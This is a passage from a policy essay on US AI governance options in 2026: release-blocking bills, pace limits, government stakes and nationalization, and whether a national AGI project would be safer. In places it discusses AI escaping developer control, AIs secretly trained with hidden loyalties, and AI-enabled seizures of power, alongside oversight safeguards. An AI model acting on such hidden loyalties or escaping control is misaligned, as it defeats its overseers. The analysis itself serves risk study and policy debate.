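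Khan also warns that companies could spend years under neither state nor federal rules. Congress can cancel state laws the day a bill passes, but there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or self-improvement, and certified assessors don't exist yet. She suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

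If CAISI warned against releasing a model and the model then caused a disaster, the public would ask why officials couldn't stop the release. Testing without a veto could last for years if no such disaster happened, but it would probably not survive one.

### The power to block a release

Several senators tried to add that power in 2025 and 2026. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced one such bill in 2025. The Energy Department would run the tests, and a company that released a covered model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day, according to a summary by ObjectSecurity. The bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would also direct officials to develop options for managing superintelligence, including nationalization, so a testing law can openly prepare for a government takeover.

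In mid-September 2026, the two senators pressed for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The effort failed in the Senate on September 29, the day Trump and six companies signed the Accord. Other senators were negotiating a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

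Anthropic offered Congress its own draft AI safety bill, which Politico published in October. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. The department would then ask a judge to block the release, according to Neely's *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026).

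Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The draft adds a blocking power that no current statute explicitly grants, but it could also remove existing authority. If Congress allowed blocking only above a high threshold, the steel seizure case suggests that a president who blocked a model below it would be acting against Congress's will, where his authority is weakest. The restriction on Fable 5 might not have met Anthropic's test, since the company considered the flaw narrow.

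People worried about arbitrary government could see that as a strength. The word "imminent" is harder to defend. If officials thought a model had a one-in-fifty chance of causing a $100 billion disaster within two years, the expected loss would be $2 billion, but a judge might not call the danger imminent.

Each of the three December bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer sponsor the SAFE AI Act, the only one with a formal Republican sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff sponsors the MONITOR Act. Trahan revised the third bill, FRONTIER, without Obernolte, though she said they were still talking.

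| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a release | Limits on the pace of development | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Only the company | None, but CAISI would measure self-improvement | Overridden |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators | A judge, at Commerce's request | None reported | Some overridden |
| FRONTIER, revised | Independent verifiers | Commerce | None | Kept |
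| MONITOR | Independent verifiers | Commerce, which must approve each covered model | None | Kept |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary | CAISI could set them | Kept |

SAFE AI covers internal use most directly, because government evaluators would test a model before the company's own staff could deploy it. FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards, so its verifiers would rely more on what each company had promised. Private verifiers could start sooner than a new corps of federal inspectors, but companies might look for a lenient verifier.

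Government testing also carries the risk that an administration feuding with a company, as Trump's was with Anthropic, could use a test to punish it. MONITOR would make this easier than an emergency power would, because officials can stop a model under a licensing law by doing nothing, while an emergency power requires them to issue an order and defend it. A license is safer for companies if the law provides published standards, a deadline for decisions and a right to appeal, none of which the current federal process offers.

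In the earlier example, a developer wants to release a model that can break into the control systems of power plants. OpenAI's plan would require the company to publish that finding but allow the release. Under Anthropic's plan, Commerce would have to persuade a judge that a billion-dollar attack was imminent to block the release. Under MONITOR, officials could withhold approval. FRONTIER and SAFE AI would let them order the company to stop.

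Timing could matter as much as these differences. Under SAFE AI, officials could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would begin 18 months after enactment. If Trump signed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. At the pace METR measured in 2026, the length of software tasks that models can complete would double five times in 18 months, a 32-fold increase. The July version of FRONTIER gave officials 180 days to write three main sets of rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). That shorter deadline would help only if the government could hire the people needed to meet it.

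None of the bills is likely to pass in its present form. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them, and Trump could veto them. But a law that let officials block a single model would give them less reason to seize a company. It would also get them used to deciding which models can be released.

### Limits on the pace of development

Besides a veto over finished models, SAFE AI would let CAISI set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources that go into development, and require a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. No American law now limits what companies may train, but under these powers the government would share that decision.

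OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future", as Hashim and colleagues report. Any limit on capability needs a way to measure it. One candidate is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Better predictions bring the number down, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

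Developers could get around such a limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks, because perplexity doesn't measure how well a model plans or completes long tasks. Ball and Ramakrishnan found the same problem with compute thresholds, since companies can keep the measured number steady while making progress in other ways. Whatever the measure, a limit set by law would avoid the antitrust risk of an agreement among competitors.

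SB 27, one of California's December bills, would limit how much computing some developers use for frontier research. From April 2027, a developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on this research could devote no more than a set percentage of its computing to it, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The developer would also have to wait a set period before using a new model to automate its own research. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsoring organizations.

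A percentage cap mostly causes a one-time delay, with less effect on the pace of progress afterwards. Suppose a company devotes 80 percent of its computing to research, the state caps the share at 40 percent, and the company's total computing doubles every year. Its research computing halves on the first day, recovers within a year and then keeps doubling. The wait before internal use could slow progress more, because it interrupts the loop in which each model helps to build the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, notes that the bill could also lead to direct speed limits, which officials would adjust over time.

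Pace limits would do the most harm of these measures if officials misjudged the danger. They would delay medicines and defensive software along with weapons, and a state or country that adopted them alone would slow down while others continued. They might reduce the pressure for a government takeover, since officials would have more time to respond to each model. But a government that sets the speed of research and decides how companies use their chips already has much of the control that a takeover would bring.

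### Whether early preparation leads to control

In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock (2026) argue that the government should prepare now and postpone most restrictions. They say nobody can predict what very powerful AI will do, but a government needs years to hire experts, set up secure testing and draft flexible powers, so waiting until the danger is obvious would leave too little time to respond sensibly. Because the stakes are so high, they would spend almost any amount of public money on this capacity, even on a measure with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing. They expect the harm to innovation to be negligible.

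The strongest objection is that officials who can review models will come to control them. George Davida raised this fear about the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers. Events in 2026 give it some support. In June, Trump's order ruled out using its voluntary reviews as a basis for licensing, but six months later a senator introduced a bill that Hashim and colleagues say would in effect turn the administration's approach into a formal licensing system. Winter and Bullock concede that regulatory regimes tend to be "stickier" than people expect.

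Still, Schiff and other lawmakers were reacting to break-ins, attacks and companies' warnings, and would probably have wanted stronger rules even if CAISI had never tested a model. The cryptography review didn't become compulsory either. The restriction on Fable 5 suggests that officials with power but little capacity will use blunt measures, while better-prepared officials might have asked for a specific fix.

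Congress could reduce the risk by funding testers permanently but making any power to block releases expire after a few years. Lawmakers would then have to vote publicly on whether officials still needed the power. This would offer only modest protection, because lawmakers often renew temporary powers, as they have with most of the Defense Production Act.

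## Would government ownership or a national project be safer?

Neither government ownership nor a national project would clearly be safer than company control. A single national project would end the race between American companies and make models harder for most thieves to steal. But it would also concentrate power and could intensify the race with China. A small government stake in a company would do little for safety unless it came with special voting rights.

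### Four forms of public control

On June 5, 2026, Trump said that the government might take shares in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". Stan noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026) that the plan had no legal mechanism.

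In July, Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Sam Altman was suggesting the government receive a 5 percent stake in each leading AI company. *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (Techdirt, 2026) put the value of OpenAI's 5 percent at about $42.6 billion. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026).

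Five percent of OpenAI's shares would give the government almost no control, because the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors. Control depends more on the terms of a stake than on its size. In August 2025 the government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, but it got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most questions. Two months earlier it had taken a single golden share in U.S. Steel, which lets the president veto decisions such as moving production abroad. A similar share in an AI company could let the president veto the release of new models.

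A passive stake could make officials less willing to act. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raised the conflict between owning a company and regulating it. If officials blocked a model and OpenAI's share price fell by a tenth, the public's stake would lose about $4.3 billion. The federal government could easily absorb that, but if the fund paid dividends to citizens, blocking a model would reduce voters' income.

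Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company. That could give the public control, but only if the shares carried enough votes.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose public ownership if investors decide that the two companies can't make money. The government would turn their research divisions into national laboratories overseen by Congress. Local or regional bodies would run the computing, much as they run water and electricity. Public managers would decide what to train and release. But Google, Meta and xAI would stay private, so the government would still need rules for them.

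In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) wants the government to seize AI companies whether or not they fail, and to pay their owners nothing. Ackerman calls this a question of sovereignty and suggests using the Defense Production Act, but that law contains no power to seize a company, and the Constitution requires compensation. Seizure would give the state every decision the companies' boards now make. Ackerman also fears that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state, but seizing them would give the government that runs it direct control of their models.

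The single national project that Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* might not involve public ownership. He imagined a joint venture in which the core researchers would move to a secure site, and officials would control the purpose of the work, who could join it and who could use the results. After the most dangerous period, companies could develop civilian uses, as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

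These proposals differ in their aims as well as in how much control they give the government, so an argument for one can be an argument against another. Schneier and Nathan Sanders want public laboratories to be open and to stop pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they consider fanciful. Aschenbrenner wants a secret project to reach superintelligence before China does.

### Whether the state would guard models better

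Better security is one of the main arguments for a national project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, but companies do face attackers with far more resources than ordinary criminals. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) cites a finding by the research organization RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights.

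Aschenbrenner thinks adequate security would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, limits on their freedom to leave, and physical protection for data centers. A private employer would struggle to impose all this. But the state's security record is mixed. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, and in 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools obtained from the NSA, which criminals and foreign governments then used around the world.

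The government could also protect several companies without merging them, as Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It could provide strong security itself or require companies to pay for it. A merged project would have fewer systems to defend, but it would be a more valuable target and might provoke earlier and more serious attacks.

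These effects could cancel out, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each of five companies has a 10 percent chance of losing its best model to thieves in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41 percent. If government help halved each company's risk, the total would fall to about 23 percent. A merged project with the same protection would have a 5 percent risk if attackers tried no harder than before. But if attackers focused on the project and made theft four times as likely, its risk would be 20 percent, only slightly lower than the 23 percent for separately protected companies.

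Davidson and Hadshar expect a merger to work better against criminals and terrorists than against China, which has the means and motive to try harder. So the case for state help with security is strong, but it doesn't establish that the state should also decide what companies build. Schneier and Nathan Sanders's plan might even make theft easier or unnecessary, since a laboratory that published its weights would make them available to everyone.

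### Racing at home and with China

A single project would remove the fear that a careful company will lose customers to a careless one. It would also avoid the antitrust problem companies face when they try to slow down together. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government could set one standard for pausing and apply it to all frontier work, whereas a version of Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival pulled ahead.

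Fewer projects could also mean fewer chances for a disastrous mistake. If five developers each had an independent 10 percent chance of losing control of a dangerous model, the risk of at least one failure would be about 41 percent. Their risks aren't fully independent, though, because they train models in similar ways and could all miss the same flaw. A single rushed project might also be more dangerous than any of the five.

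Regulation could reduce racing between companies without merging them. Davidson and Hadshar add that competition sometimes improves safety, because companies examine each other's products and try to look more responsible than their rivals. Teams inside a national project might also race each other for promotion or computing capacity.

The effect on the US lead over China is harder to predict. Pooling American chips could extend the lead, which would give the project time to stop and fix safety problems. But China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. For example, if pooling extended an 8-month lead to 14 months but a Chinese merger then cut it by 9, the United States would have a 5-month lead, shorter than the one it started with.

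Pausing might also become harder politically. The leaders of a project created to beat China would need to explain to Congress why they were giving up part of their lead. Aschenbrenner hopes the United States can calm other countries by sharing the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promising not to use it offensively against them, in return for limits on their own projects. China would find that promise difficult to trust, since the United States would be gaining the power to break it.

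### Whether several companies spread power

Davidson and Hadshar think centralization is probably harmful on balance, mainly because it would concentrate power, though they stress that they are very uncertain. With only one project, no rival would have the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. The project could keep its best models to itself, because no competitors would push it to sell them. It would also work more closely with the president than several companies could.

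At worst, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control of the country. Davidson and Hadshar worry about "secret loyalties", where someone secretly trains an AI to serve them instead of its official owners. Several independent teams would be more likely to discover this than one team checking its own work.

Barnett and Scher doubt that having several companies would spread power much. They expect great economic inequality even with many developers, and say a company could still try to seize power through extortion or other means. They accept that having several developers might make such a seizure less likely, but consider the overall effect unclear. Aschenbrenner thinks the head of a private company with superintelligence could overthrow the government.

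Whether government ownership or a national project would be safer depends partly on how far ahead the leading developer gets. Companies with similar models can check each other, but they can do little about a rival whose AI has put it years ahead. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes the extreme case, in which the first project to build AGI, whether private or public, becomes a de facto world government.

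Some rules could keep the leader from getting so far ahead. Davidson and Hadshar suggest requiring it to offer cheap access to models close to its best, or to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing. ("Effective" computing counts improvements in methods as well as the number of operations.) Selling weights would spread power but also make theft more likely, because more companies would have to guard dangerous models.

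A national project could have similar limits, but a government could abandon them whenever they became inconvenient. In one design, the project would only train basic models and test their safety, while private companies adapted the models and sold them to the public. Competition is a more reliable check than a policy like this, because a private company that stops selling useful products loses money to its rivals.

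### Elected officials and private executives

Aschenbrenner considers private control of superintelligence more radical than government control, because courts, elections and officers' duty to refuse illegal orders have restrained American presidents for more than two centuries. He writes that AI companies' special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them. Voters also can't remove company heads such as Dario Amodei or Mark Zuckerberg, as they can a president.

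That argument is strongest for decisions that affect people who never chose to be a company's customers, such as whether to accept a risk of mass death. But government ownership doesn't guarantee public scrutiny. Aschenbrenner himself notes that Congress and even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm an AI project's main officials.

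Private ownership can also protect the public from the government. Anthropic could refuse to let the military use its models for mass surveillance because it was a separate company with its own lawyers and customers. The managers of a state laboratory could object to such use, but the government could replace them. Private ownership isn't dependable protection either, since a company's next chief executive might accept the work.

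Even a small government stake could be abused. Mike Masnick of Techdirt describes Trump's idea as a demand for a cut in return for leaving companies alone. He also asks how the money would reach the public, and who would bear the loss if AI shares fell. Informal talks between a president and chief executives don't protect against these problems, but a law could address some of them by putting the shares in an independent fund and setting in advance how it votes and pays out.

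A national project would also outlast the president who created it, so its supporters would have to accept that a politician they distrust might one day control it.

### Competence and speed

Adam Thierer argues against every form of public ownership in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He sees markets as a way to discover which ideas work. Under public ownership, officials would have to choose which companies to support and which technical approaches to pursue, and he expects this to reduce competition and innovation. He would deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and general regulation.

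Thierer applies this argument both to outright ownership and to "soft" nationalization, by which he means equity stakes and profit sharing. It fits outright ownership better, because a fund with no votes wouldn't choose OpenAI's research projects. Officials might still favor a company they partly owned when they awarded contracts.

Schneier and Sanders think competition wastes resources because companies repeatedly train similar models at enormous cost. A public laboratory could train fewer models and spend only on what benefits the public. But the duplication has some value. If one company's method fails, another may already be trying something better, while a single laboratory could spend years on the wrong approach.

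Staffing is a more immediate problem. Schneier and Sanders would bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service, where ordinary salaries are capped at about $200,000 a year. Leading AI researchers can earn millions, and under this plan, those who didn't want the lower pay could leave for Google or Meta.

Aschenbrenner prefers a government project because he thinks start-ups are even less suited than the government to managing superintelligence. He doesn't assume that the government would do the job well. He recalls that officials gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for early nuclear research, and that another physicist, Leo Szilard, thought official slowness had delayed the atomic bomb by at least a year.

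Whether slowness counts against a national project depends on which risks worry you most. To Thierer, slowness means lost medicines, products and economic growth. To someone who fears losing control of AI, a bureaucratic project that takes twice as long might be safer, provided that other countries don't use the time to get ahead with something more dangerous.

### Safeguards for a national project

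Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development. She proposes seven safeguards in case it does:

1. Rapid reporting. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after large increases in computing, and whenever a model showed certain dangerous abilities. An emergency channel would carry urgent warnings to the president. Employees could also challenge a decision anonymously through a representative.
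2. Power to pause. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run, but keeping it stopped would need approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order a halt.
3. A board with binding authority. Congress would give civilian technical experts the power to approve or refuse the training of larger models and their use inside the project.
4. Separate audit and risk teams. One would check whether the safety measures worked, while the other would estimate the chance of catastrophe before each major step.
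5. A geopolitics division. It would track foreign progress and plan for crises such as a theft of weights, a threat of war or an attempted coup by people inside the project. It would be separate from the developers, who might exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster.
6. A verification project. A national laboratory would develop ways to check whether countries were obeying an agreement to limit AI.
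7. Limits on automated research. The board would decide how much authority AI systems could have over research and how much they could speed it up.

Before each major step, such as starting to train a model or letting staff use it, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. The board could approve the step only by supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more capable than those of 2025. So her rules would probably force the project to stop and wait for better science.

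These safeguards would be much stricter than anything American companies face now, but they would be only as strong as the board's independence. One of her models for the board is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members the president appoints and the Senate confirms. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, before his term ended. A president who could do the same to an AI board could remove members who voted to stop a training run.

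Hastings-Woodhouse mostly leaves the concentration of power out of her report, though it is the main reason Davidson and Hadshar oppose centralization. Her proposals would do more to prevent accidents than to stop a president from misusing a model that worked perfectly. Most of them also don't need a national project, since Congress could require private companies to write safety cases, give staff the power to pause work, and set up independent risk teams.

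### Barnett and Scher's ratings and the case for a halt

Barnett and Scher rated four possible futures on four dangers. One danger is "lock-in", in which harmful values or institutions become permanent, for example under a worldwide dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-touch oversight | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
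| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

By these ratings, moving from light-touch oversight to a national project would reduce misuse but make war and lock-in more likely. The risk of losing control would stay high, because the project would still be racing to build AI that nobody knows how to control. Barnett and Scher think loss of control would probably cause human extinction, so they consider neither option acceptable. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of extinction or similar catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which helps explain why they give more weight to concentration of power.

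The ratings are only two researchers' judgments, and they apply to a national project that races for superintelligence and a decisive advantage over other countries. A public laboratory that avoided AGI, as Schneier and Nathan Sanders want, might score very differently. The low rating for misuse is also optimistic, because an American project could keep its own models from terrorists but couldn't recall Chinese open-weight models already in circulation. To keep misuse low, it would also have to stop dangerous development abroad, which could lead to war.

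Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work worldwide. Governments would need to know where advanced chips are, monitor large data centers and agree on how to respond to violations. Building the switch would not commit anyone to using it, but Barnett and Scher hope governments would eventually use it to halt frontier development, perhaps for decades, until researchers could show that it was safe to continue. Low-risk uses, such as specialized AI for medicine, could go on.

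A halt would be hard to enforce. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, while an inspector in a data center would find no physical trace showing whether its chips had done permitted or forbidden work. Chips that could report on their own use might help, but they would take years to develop and install. Meanwhile, better training methods would let people do more with the chips they already had. Barnett and Scher also admit that controlling the world's computing could help an authoritarian government, which is why even their preferred option gets a medium rating for lock-in.

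Their low ratings therefore apply to a halt that works. They don't include the chance that governments never agree to one, or that a country cheats while the others wait. A fair comparison would multiply each option's benefits by its chance of success, but nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance for a halt or for a well-run national project.

Barnett and Scher reject both light-touch oversight and a national project, so their arguments against one don't support the other. A reader could accept their warnings about company control and still think a government project would be worse. Someone who rejects nationalization could also favor strict licensing of private companies, or the joint project between governments that Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores.

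A national project might make a halt easier within the United States, since officials would have to stop one developer instead of several. Barnett and Scher suggest that such a project could switch to designing the technology to enforce a worldwide halt. Its leaders would first have to recognize the danger in time and give up the race they were appointed to win.
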